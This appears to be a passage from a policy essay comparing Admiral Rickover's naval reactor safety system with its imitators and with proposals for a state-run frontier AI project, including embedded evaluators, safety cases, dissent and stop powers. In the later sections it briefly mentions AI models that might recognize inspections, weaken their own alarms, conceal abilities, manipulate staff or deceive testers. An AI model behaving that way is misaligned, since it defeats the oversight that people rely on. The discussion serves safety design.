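The investigators found that the shuttle program did not work like a carrier's flight deck, although NASA's managers had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble. Engineers who were worried about the foam had little direct contact with the managers running the mission, and the safety staff said almost nothing. Sagan would have expected something close to this.

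The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's requirements and every waiver, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. That arrangement was much closer to SUBSAFE than to Naval Reactors, where one director answers for both the work and its safety. Bowman told Congress that NASA might benefit from some of his program's practices, but he did not prescribe a solution (*Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*, 2003). In 2004, Mosquera said more confidently that making safety part of every worker's job would suit other complex and unforgiving technologies.

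By early 2005 NASA had given the authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to named specialists. A new administrator soon moved much of it to the engineering departments of NASA's field centers. NASA and the Navy also agreed to take part in each other's engineering investigations (NASA, 2003).

A test came in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both refused to recommend the next shuttle launch because more foam might come loose. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them. The two did not appeal, because the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight went safely. Under SUBSAFE, either objection could have kept a submarine in port. NASA had improved on 2003 by making dissent visible, but it had not given dissenters a veto.

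The flight record cannot settle whether the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, according to Defense Daily's *Shuttle Columbia inquiry offers sobering grist for aviation safety at large*. It flew 22 more missions before retiring the shuttle in 2011 and lost none. At the old loss rate, the chance of that was still about two in three:

(111 ÷ 113)²² ≈ 0.67

### An admiral at the Department of Energy

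James Watkins, a retired admiral who had worked for Rickover, became Secretary of Energy in 1989. His department's nuclear weapons plants were old and polluted, and their operators were used to policing themselves. That June, federal agents raided the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made plutonium parts for bombs. Watkins sent "tiger teams" of inspectors to 35 sites over the next three years and hired people from the nuclear Navy.

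Watkins borrowed the inspections and the demand for formal procedures from Naval Reactors. But Naval Reactors inspects plants it designed, run by people it trained. Watkins's inspectors visited plants that others had built decades earlier, where contractors employed nearly everyone, and then left.

*Safety Management of Complex, High-Hazard Organizations* (Matthews, McConnell and DiNunno, 2004), a study for the federal board that oversees these sites, describes the oversight in that period as frequent but disorganized and says that contractors struggled with changing requirements. Production collapsed, and risk fell partly because the plants were doing so little. Rocky Flats stopped making bomb parts in 1989 and never resumed.

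That verdict may be a little hard on Watkins. Production would have fallen anyway because the Cold War was ending and the military needed fewer weapons, and some of the plants probably should have closed. But Rickover kept his reactors running safely, and a program that becomes safer mainly by stopping work has not reproduced that achievement.

By 2004 the department was moving back toward its earlier approach. Matthews and colleagues report that it planned to offer contractors large financial rewards for finishing on time and within budget, and to rely more on the contractors' own safety assessments. Matthews and colleagues feared that these changes would make a rare disaster more likely. Naval Reactors, in the same department, paid its laboratories a fixed fee with no such rewards.

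The Department of Energy had run Naval Reactors jointly with the Navy for decades. In a 2002 letter, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board called it a "model program" whose workers received much less radiation than those in the department as a whole, partly because they do different work. The board was still learning from the Navy in 2014, when a retired admiral described the submarine safety program to it (Eccles 2014, *A Culture of Safety*). Having Naval Reactors within the department seems to have done little to improve safety in the rest of it.

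### Britain and Australia

Britain had a much better starting point. Under a 1958 agreement, it bought a complete American submarine reactor plant for HMS *Dreadnought*, which entered service in 1963. Rickover arranged for Westinghouse to deal directly with Rolls-Royce. He expected the British to develop their own reactors after that, and they did, using the same basic technology.

Britain borrowed the reactor plant, much of the engineering knowledge and many of the operating practices, but it did not put everything under one long-serving director. Today the Ministry of Defence has its own nuclear safety regulator, separate from the people who run the submarines, and a civil regulator licenses several of the shipyards and factories.

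The Royal Navy has had no known reactor accident. In May 2000 HMS *Tireless* developed a leak in its primary coolant system and spent almost a year under repair in Gibraltar, while the navy checked its other attack submarines for the same fault. In 2012 a test reactor in Scotland showed slight radioactivity in its coolant from a tiny flaw in the fuel covering, and the government did not tell the public for two years. Britain has avoided accidents but has been slow to disclose small problems, which is very similar to the American record. Britain's experience suggests that a navy may not need a single powerful director, at least if it starts with a proven plant.

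Australia has a more ambitious plan to buy *Virginia*-class submarines in the 2030s under the AUKUS agreement with Britain and the United States, although it has no nuclear power industry. Australian sailors already attend the American Navy's nuclear school. The three governments use "stewardship" to mean everything Australia must be able to do before it takes charge of a reactor, including regulation, maintenance and waste storage. A 2024 law created an independent naval nuclear regulator, so the operator will not regulate itself. Australia has yet to operate a naval reactor, and the results will not be known for many years.

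### Hospitals and the Berkeley list

Many organizations have adopted the Berkeley findings rather than Rickover's rules. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) reports that the Navy applied the findings to its Aegis missile cruisers after one of the ships, USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Hospitals have been the most enthusiastic adopters. They usually work from five principles that the organizational theorist Karl Weick and two colleagues drew up in 1999, which include a preoccupation with failure and deference to whoever knows most about the problem.

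The most famous success was in Michigan, where about 100 intensive care units tried to prevent infections from the tubes that doctors place in large veins. Staff followed a short checklist, and nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step. Within three months the typical unit's infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of tube use to zero.

England then copied the program, with groups of hospitals joining at different times. Infections fell by more than half, but they had also been falling in hospitals that had not joined yet, so much of the improvement probably had other causes, such as wider campaigns against infection. This evidence is unusually good because the hospitals yet to join served as a comparison group, without which the program would have looked like a clear success.

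Broader claims are harder to check. One group of five hospitals in Iowa reported that serious safety events fell to zero over about nine years of work on its culture. An event counted only if staff had departed from accepted standards of care, which leaves room for judgment and makes these events much harder to count than infections.

Borrowers may also copy a practice without knowing what it was for. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on the Berkeley research, repeats an old story about a gun drill with a step that nobody could explain. A veteran of the First World War finally recognized that one of the men was holding the horses, which the crew no longer had. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) warn about organizations that treat risk management as an end in itself. A hospital, for example, could hold a daily safety meeting for years without anyone mentioning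 a real problem.

### Which conditions seem to matter?

Naval Reactors has had five advantages that a program copying it may lack. Its technology has been mature since about 1960. It is the only buyer, so it can insist on its standards. It controls who operates the plants. Crews can usually tell quickly when something has gone wrong. The Navy and Congress have tolerated delays. The table gives a rough judgment of how far each copy shared these advantages.

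| Case | Mature technology | One buyer | Control of staffing | Clear failure signals | Patience with delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shippingport | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Safe but expensive |
| Civil plants under INPO | Yes | No | No | Mostly | Partly | Far more reliable |
| Shaw's program | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Harmful to safety research |
| NASA | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | More open dissent, effect on safety unknown |
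| Energy Department | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Less risk, much less output |
| Britain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No known reactor accident |
| Australia | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Untested | Too early to judge |
| Hospitals | Mostly | No | Partly | For infections | No | Mixed |

The model's success elsewhere correlates best with mature technology and clear signs of failure. Having one buyer seems to matter less than Rickover's methods would suggest, since INPO succeeded with dozens of utilities and Shaw did badly with one government agency. Shared risk partly replaced a single buyer for the utilities. Each knew that another accident anywhere could close all their plants, so they had good reason to put pressure on the worst performer. Rival companies do not always have so much to lose from one another's mistakes.

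The pattern could easily be misleading, because five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways and there are only eight cases. Knowing that a program did well also makes it tempting to call its technology mature. Leveson and colleagues note that Perrow admitted a similar problem with his own theory, in that he may have judged how tightly coupled an industry was partly from how often it had accidents.

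The cases are also not a random sample. Organizations tend to look for a model just after a disaster, when their record is at its worst and some improvement is likely whatever they do. The civil nuclear industry and the Energy Department both did this. Attempts that were quietly abandoned are less likely to have left a record, which makes copying look more successful than it is. Shaw's case may have the opposite effect, because people remember it mainly as a warning.

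## Who proposes a state-run frontier AI project, and who cites Rickover?

As of December 2026, nobody has tried Rickover's whole method on frontier AI. Private companies still build America's most capable models, but some national security hawks and some socialists support the idea of a state-run project. A few writers have suggested Rickover as the example to follow, though they want quite different things from him.

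### How far the government has gone

President Trump has mostly promised to leave the industry alone. In September 2026 he rejected calls for a slowdown and said he would not "hinder or stifle" AI's growth (Ma, *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*, 2026). He also promised an AI czar and an "AI Force", which he likened to the Space Force (ABC News, *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'*, 2026). These plans fall far short of a government effort to build frontier models.

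On June 2 Trump signed an order asking some developers to give the government 30 days to review their frontier models before release. He had put off signing a broader version in May, reportedly after calls from technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the review is voluntary and that the order disclaims any intent to create a licensing system.

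Even without a licensing system, the government can restrict a model that a company has already released. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Another company had apparently warned that foreign adversaries could get around the models' restrictions on finding software vulnerabilities.

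People who want more state control can mean any of the following.

| Arrangement | What the government gets | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review | An early look at new models | In place since June |
| Licensing | The power to refuse a release | Proposed in Congress |
| Evaluators inside companies | Its own view of the work | Proposed in Congress |
| Compelled production | First call on a company's products, perhaps on its own terms | Threatened in February |
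| Shares in companies | Part of the profits, and perhaps a vote | Under discussion |
| Public ownership | Control of the whole organization | Proposed by outside writers |

Naval Reactors combines several of these, since the government owns its laboratories but contractors run them. A state AI project organized the same way would not have to abolish the companies.

### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

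The government came closest to compelling an AI company in a dispute about military use. Anthropic's contract barred the Pentagon from using Claude, the company's AI model, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department 180 days to make all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use." On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act unless the company agreed by that Friday.

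The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two of its powers. The government can put its orders ahead of other customers', which it does regularly. It can also force a company to accept a contract, and allocate goods and services on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary. This second power is largely untested, although Trump and Biden used it to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic.

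Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks much depends on whether the government is demanding an existing product or a new one. The regulations generally let a company refuse an order for an item it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The Pentagon could argue that Claude without the contract's restrictions is the same model on different terms. Anthropic could reply that it does not sell unrestricted Claude to anyone, so the Pentagon is asking for a new product. Rozenshtein considers the question open, though the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government.

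Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safety restrictions would be harder to defend. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and courts have recently been skeptical of agencies that claim vast powers under vague laws. Anthropic could also argue that training a model is speech, which is an unsettled First Amendment question. The threat could still work without a court ruling. Refusing an order is a crime, so a company would probably have to comply under protest while it asked a judge to intervene.

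Anthropic refused anyway. That Friday night Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its tools, Business Today (2026) reported. In March the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk under two laws. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation.

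That worry is reasonable, and the *Thresher* disaster shows that a protective shutdown can come at the worst possible moment. But Anthropic had argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Rickover's office could raise the same kind of objection to a ship the Navy wanted at sea, and the Navy could not simply overrule it on reactor safety. More state control does not necessarily mean more caution, since in this case the state was the one pushing for faster deployment.

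The act's future use is uncertain too. Trump has cited it in arguing that existing law is enough to deal with dangerous AI. Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reported in September that the act was due to expire in December and that nobody had tested such powers against frontier models. Lawfare shortlisted three national security laws, including this act, that might let a president require vetting before release, and quickly dismissed the other two.

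### A Manhattan Project for AI

The best-known call for a national project came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. It recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

In "IV. The Project", a chapter of his long June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He thought the leading companies might more or less voluntarily merge into a joint venture with the government, and that the government's relationship with them could resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing. He did not expect the military to employ the researchers directly.

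Aschenbrenner argued for a state-run project because he thought startups could not protect their models from a determined foreign intelligence service. He also thought that an AI much smarter than people would be a weapon, and that elected governments, not chief executives, should control weapons that powerful. He argued that competing companies would find it hard to slow down for safety. He imagined a week in which tests of a new system give ambiguous warnings, intelligence reports show that China has stolen the previous system, and someone has to decide whether to delay training by three months. He doubted that ordinary regulation could keep up.

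He admitted he was not confident that a government project would handle such decisions well. The naval record gives some reason for doubt. A state project would not face commercial pressure, but it would still be racing a foreign power. The Soviet submarine program was also a state project in a military race, and several of its reactor cores melted.

It is too early to judge Aschenbrenner's forecast. The federal government has become much more involved with the AI companies since 2024, as he expected, but it has not merged them, and the president promises not to hinder them.

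In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) tried to work out what such a project would require. They run Gladstone AI, a firm that studies the national security risks of AI, and interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year. They concluded that China's government had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. One researcher told them of a running joke that his lab was China's leading AI lab. They also described an attack costing about $20,000 that could disable a multibillion-dollar data center for six months. Teams studying the problem, they reported, doubted that anyone could bring an existing data center up to the necessary standard.

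Much of this is hard to check because most of the sources are anonymous and the published text has many redactions. The proposals for running the project are easier to evaluate. Harris and Harris thought the most likely owner was the Department of Energy, which also houses Naval Reactors.

Most of the specialists they asked, including some in government, did not think the government could run a frontier AI project well from day to day, because the work moves too fast. They recommended a partnership in which companies develop the models and the government supervises, concentrating on security, control of the AI and the chain of command. Rickover would probably have disliked this. His headquarters decided technical questions itself, because he did not think an office could supervise work it did not understand in detail.

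Money is another obstacle. Harris and Harris expected the largest data-center companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, mostly for AI. That is about 140 times what Congress gave Naval Reactors through the Department of Energy for 2026. They suggested letting private investors keep profits from models the project could safely sell, while the government paid for security and oversight. But investors waiting for a return would bring back some of the commercial pressure the project was supposed to remove.

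Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, accept the case for a large national program but want it to resemble the Apollo moon program. Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They calculate that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost about 0.4% of US annual output, or $100 billion a year today. The Manhattan Project was secret, military and aimed at one product, whereas Apollo was public and civilian. They argue that AI has too many uses for the Manhattan approach, and that secrecy would destroy public trust and encourage a race with China.

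### Public ownership and the case against it

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue from economics. A frontier model is expensive to train and loses its value within months, and free rivals are not far behind. If investors decide that the two companies can never make enough money, Schneier and Sanders want the government to nationalize them. The companies' research would move to something like the national laboratories, and public utilities would run the computers. Schneier and Sanders would also end the pursuit of AGI, which they call a "fanciful" goal, and cut researchers' pay to civil service levels.

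Schneier and Sanders's plan applies only if the companies fail, which has not happened. The companies could also lose the people who make them worth saving, since the two accept that staff who dislike the pay can leave. Even Naval Reactors, with its prestige, has trouble attracting qualified engineers.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman would have the government take over AI companies without waiting for a failure. In October he argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) that a few very rich men should not control a weapon of mass destruction that also threatens people's jobs and freedom. Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, so he replied in November, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the companies. The dispute over Claude suggests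 that the act is a weak basis for confiscation. Lawyers disagree about whether it can even change the terms on which a company sells its product, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes.

Other proposals would give the public a share without taking over the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of each large AI company. By June, Trump administration officials had reportedly held early talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about taking shares or splitting profits. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) mocked Republicans for supporting the kind of public ownership they used to condemn.

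Adam Thierer opposes all of this in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalization and shares or profit-splitting "soft", and thinks that under both, officials would choose which firms and technical ideas deserve support. He thinks people discover which ideas work through competition. He would deal with AI's harms through general regulation and broad taxes.

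The history of reactors partly supports Thierer. Milton Shaw could end work on the molten-salt reactor because he controlled the money, and nobody can now say how good it might have been. But Thierer's argument is mainly about innovation, and it is less persuasive about rare disasters, where a company may discover that an idea was bad only after it has harmed other people.

### What people want from Rickover

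Most supporters of a national project take the Manhattan Project as their model. Fewer cite Rickover, and those who do tend to be connected with the Navy.

Two serving naval officers, Connor McLemore and Eric Jimenez, wanted someone like Rickover to speed up the Navy's AI work. In *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?*, written for War on the Rocks when the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center was still new, they complained that the Navy's AI projects were small and slow and kept losing money to older programs. Rickover had gone from a formal requirement to a working nuclear submarine in under eight years. They proposed a single officer, answerable to the head of the Navy, who would control the AI program's structure, training and staff. An agreement with the new center would give that officer a second source of authority, as the Atomic Energy Commission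 had given Rickover.

*Hyman Rickover and the Birth of Nuclear Power* (Clare, 2026) similarly uses Rickover as evidence that one person can change what the military builds, though it doesn't discuss AI. Clare credits him with the first push for a nuclear power program. That is generous, because in the official history the Navy was already sending a group to Oak Ridge when Mills chose Rickover to join it.

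McLemore and Jimenez also cite Rickover's safety record to argue that operators should be well trained and that accountable officers, not contractors, should oversee AI weapons. Sailors would learn general theory before their own system, as they do in the nuclear program, and would learn not to trust algorithms blindly. But when McLemore and Jimenez say the nuclear fleet had never had "a single radiological incident", they confuse incidents, of which there have been many, with reactor accidents. They also think rigid procedures would not suit AI weapons in a confused battle, although strict procedures were central to how Rickover's crews worked.

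Their two uses of Rickover conflict. An officer whose career depends on getting AI into the fleet quickly has a reason to overlook its faults. Rickover had the same conflict of interest, and he managed it partly by staying in the job long enough to deal with the consequences of his mistakes. A new AI chief on a normal naval posting of three or four years would leave before having to do the same.

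The most recent proposal, from May 2026, is mainly about construction. Mike Hewitt called in the Washington Times for a national "Rickover Plan" for AI. *Nuclear-powered compute demands one standard, one accountable office and one national mission* (Hermann, 2026) summarizes the plan as long-term national investment in computing infrastructure, energy, chip supply chains and skilled workers. Hewitt is chief executive of IP3, which published the summary and has promoted nuclear power projects. He could profit from a national program of nuclear-powered data centers, which is a reason to want evidence from other sources.

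The comparison has some basis, because Rickover had to create an industry, including a supply of zirconium. But a data center with a perfectly safe reactor could still train a dangerous model. Hewitt's plan is modeled on Rickover's industrial achievement. The part of Rickover's work most relevant to AI safety, checking whether the product was fit to use, would need a separate plan.

### Where nuclear comparisons mislead

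In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that comparing AI with nuclear weapons has become so common that it distorts policy. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

One of her examples is the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. The heads of AI companies also make enormous decisions more or less alone, and she thinks the comparison is a useful warning against giving one person so much power. But a launch order does its damage directly, within about half an hour. An AI model, unlike a nuclear weapon, is released to the public, and the harm comes later, when some people use it for crime or sabotage.

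Gibbons writes about weapons, but a naval reactor is in some ways a better comparison with AI because it is a useful machine that people run every day and must keep from going wrong. Her warning about sole authority also applies to Rickover, since nobody inside his program could overrule him on safety. Her point about release applies as well, because the Navy controls who operates its reactors, while a company that sells a model to the public has little control over who uses it.

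## Which parts of the naval model would work for frontier AI?

The Navy's ways of organizing people should mostly work for frontier AI, because engineers and managers at an AI project can be complacent, hurried or afraid to speak up, just as they can at a shipyard. The methods that rely on how a reactor behaves are much more doubtful, because an AI model, unlike a reactor, may be able to recognize an inspection and weaken its own alarms.

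*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) assumes that the US government has taken direct control of building AGI and proposes ways to make the project safer. It takes no position on whether such a project is likely or wise. Its proposals borrow mainly from civil nuclear regulation, aviation and factories, so they are a useful comparison with Rickover's system.

| | Naval Reactors | Hastings-Woodhouse's project |
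|---|---|---|
| Final decision on safety | One director with an eight-year term | A board of technical experts, by vote |
| Before each major step | Headquarters reviews recorded evidence | Engineers argue a "safety case" before the board |
| Dissent | The director hears it and decides | A panel outside the dissenter's chain of command reviews it |
| Stopping work | Resident representatives and members of test groups | Any technical employee, for a short time |
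| Checking the work | Mostly the program's own inspectors | Separate audit and risk-estimating teams, plus government auditors |

### Expert leadership and long tenure

By law, the director of Naval Reactors must have experience in naval nuclear propulsion. A frontier AI project needs an equivalent rule at least as much, because a director who can't follow an argument about a model's behavior has to trust whoever sounds most confident, and that may be the person who wants to release the model.

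It is harder to say who counts as an expert on AI risk than on nuclear safety. Hastings-Woodhouse would choose the board in roughly the way the president and Senate choose the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose members must by law be respected experts in nuclear safety. But Hastings-Woodhouse also cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk, and therefore suggests recruiting from specialist safety organizations. These organizations are small. Rickover dealt with a similar shortage by training his own engineers, which took years.

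The board's vote would protect better against one person's bad judgment than a single director would, though Rickover would have disliked it because he thought only an individual could be responsible. If each of five members independently has a 20% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, and approval takes four votes, the board makes this mistake less than 1% of the time, compared with 20% for a single director. It would also wrongly reject more safe models, about 26% instead of 20% if each member wrongly rejects one in five. In practice all five would read the same safety case and share some of its errors, so the benefit would be smaller. A board still seems better for irreversible decisions.

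Long tenure protects a director from people who want faster results, and the director of an AI project would need that protection too. It also keeps a director in the job long enough to face the consequences of his mistakes, but this takes less time in AI, because a frontier model goes out of date within months while a reactor lasts for decades. Four years would be enough to see the results of many bad decisions. A director's technical knowledge would also go out of date much sooner than Rickover's did.

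### Evaluators inside the companies

Rickover's resident representatives worked beside the contractors but reported to him. AI companies have begun to admit people in a somewhat similar position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei said that Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. He wants the law to require this of every frontier company. The evaluators would judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate and check that it follows them.

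METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI systems, had already carried out a trial of this kind at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks. They did about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

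In 2003 each naval laboratory had about one headquarters employee for every 40 workers. By that standard, METR's team was the right size for a company of 100 people. The comparison is a little unfair, because METR was mainly investigating how much AI was speeding up research, while the naval representatives watch all the nuclear work.

METR still disagreed with part of Anthropic's assessment in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. An outsider without access to internal data would have had trouble making that case.

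METR had less control over its reports than a naval representative had. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and tell readers when those conclusions depended on redacted evidence.

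A committee of the British Parliament then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Irish business, refused to give the committee the full report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Naval Reactors also keeps most of its evidence from the public, but it let Congress's auditors read its secret incident reports in 1990. Anthropic's reason for secrecy is serious and justifies keeping the details from competitors, but it is less convincing for government reviewers who can protect secrets.

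Congress is considering three serious bills on frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table compares them with Amodei's proposal and an earlier draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress.

| Proposal | Who evaluates | When the government can stop a model |
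|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | When a release looks unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Before release, since each advanced model needs approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | When a model is dangerous, though without binding federal standards |
| Amodei's November plan | Embedded evaluators, plus government agencies or licensed testers | When a release, or training or use inside the company, poses an unacceptable risk |
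| Anthropic's October draft | Registered evaluators whom the companies may pay | When a model poses an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Rickover's arrangement because its evaluators would work for the government, which can stop a release. They would test models before companies used them internally, which matters because a dangerous model could do harm before any customer sees it.

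The Anthropic draft is the furthest from the naval model. It would forbid tying an evaluator's pay to its results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), but an evaluator who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Hashim argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that the draft might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. Amodei's November plan would give the government considerably more power.

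Government evaluators could also come to share the views of the people they work beside, especially if they hope to join the company later. Rickover countered this partly by promoting many of his representatives at headquarters. A government AI office would need to offer its evaluators similarly good careers, which would be difficult at civil service pay.

### Evidence before each step

A shipyard can't certify a submarine without recorded evidence that each critical part meets its specification. Hastings-Woodhouse would require similar evidence in the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by tests, that a system is safe for a particular use. An invented model might go through the project's checkpoints like this:

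1. Before training, the engineers present their plan to the board, along with the reasons for thinking that the training itself will be safe. A supermajority has to approve.
2. After the first and largest stage of training, the engineers test the model's abilities and report any that are on a list of dangerous ones. The board votes again before they train it further.
3. The engineers ask to use the model for research inside the project. It passes its tests, but they can't show that it isn't concealing an ability. The board refuses, much as the Navy rejects a good valve if nobody recorded which gauge tested it.
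4. The engineers return with better evidence. The board lets the model check other people's code but not design its successor.
5. Later they want to connect it to the internet. That needs a new safety case, because the earlier one assumed it had no connection.

Like SUBSAFE, this procedure guards against treating a lack of bad news as proof of safety. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) quotes Amodei's admission about Anthropic's long risk reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A rule that lists the required evidence in advance would leave the company less choice over what to include.

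The safety evidence for frontier AI is much weaker than the Navy's for its reactors. An engineer can measure a void in a steel forging, compare it with the limit and calculate whether it might grow into a crack. Nobody can yet do the equivalent for a model's intentions. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that full safety cases for models much more advanced than those of 2025 are not yet possible, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause at some point.

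Navaie (2026) explains in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that most AI research shows that a model can do something, while safety research has to show that it will never do certain things, whatever anyone asks of it. This is very hard because the range of possible requests is effectively unlimited, so no finite set of tests can cover it. Aviation engineers can aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours because they have long records and know the main ways that aircraft fail. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. The sample is tiny, but it makes a true rate above about 28% unlikely for such papers.

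Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects the government's decisions to be contested because the science of assessing AI risk is so immature. Lifland still wants the government to have the power to block models, but has more confidence in limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research. Such a limit is more like a naval requirement, since an inspector can measure whether a company meets it. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, whereas the size of a void in steel directly affects whether the steel will crack.

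### Dissent and the power to stop

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes going beyond Rickover's system of written dissents with a process like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, in which three people, ideally from outside the dissenter's chain of command, review the complaint. The dissenter could appeal, and could stay anonymous by having someone else present the case. Unlike Rickover's system, this would protect staff from a vindictive boss.

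A frontier AI project would certainly need dissent, as the naval program did. Kroll and colleagues list constant rush work and cultures of "no bad news" among the causes of past disasters, and find both in the technology industry. They recommend giving safety staff senior jobs and rewarding "curmudgeons", people who can be relied on to criticize.

Hastings-Woodhouse would also let any member of the technical staff halt a training run immediately. They would make the request through one designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member might have to justify the halt in writing to the audit and risk teams within an hour. If the threat seemed credible, the board and a senior official would hear of it within a few more hours. Longer halts would need more senior approval, to limit the damage a saboteur could do.

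Stopping for safety reasons may work even better for AI than for submarines. Stopping a training run wastes time and expensive computing but rarely puts anyone in danger, whereas shutting down the reactor on a deeply submerged submarine can. This advantage disappears once hospitals or armed forces depend on a model, because switching it off could then hurt people. A project should therefore find its reasons to stop as early as possible.

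### Keeping technical authority apart from the schedule

Under SUBSAFE, a program manager who is behind schedule can't approve a substandard part. People under pressure to deliver tend to find weak evidence convincing, so the same rule should work in AI. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing told regulators that a new system on its 737 MAX was safe partly because a similar one had worked on a military tanker. The two differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake by relying on a model's good record as a chatbot when giving it control of a company's computers.

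The board Hastings-Woodhouse proposes could forbid training or internal use but would have no say over strategy. A separate team would estimate the risk at each checkpoint but not help manage it, so nobody would assess their own precautions. In this respect, the design is closer to SUBSAFE than to Naval Reactors.

The separation would be harder to maintain than in a shipyard. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that there is no clear line between technical safety and strategy, since fear of a rival could affect how much risk the board accepts. A Navy engineer judging a thin valve wall can cite a measurement when his superiors complain, but a board member who has only an uneasy feeling about a model would find it harder to resist pressure.

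### No known design steadies itself

Kroll and colleagues argue that accidents come from whole systems, including the people, incentives and equipment around a model. Because older industries understand such systems well, they see AI as familiar enough that safety need not be reinvented from scratch. Navaie also draws on those industries but points to a problem they largely avoid: the system being tested may deceive its testers. Both are right about different parts of the Navy's methods. The first argument supports copying its rules for people, while the second weakens the case for copying its tests.

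The largest gap is in conservative design. When a pressurized-water reactor gets too hot, the physics reduces its power before anyone acts. No known AI design has a comparable property that automatically makes a model weaker when it starts to pursue the wrong goal.

The development process may even reinforce itself, because better models help researchers build better models. METR's main measure at Anthropic, an index of scores on many tests, rose about 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and an index that included all developers' models gave 1.4. The acceleration is probably real, though its size is uncertain. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up but called that judgment very uncertain. Shortages of computing power or harder research problems might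 slow development later, but neither was designed to do so.

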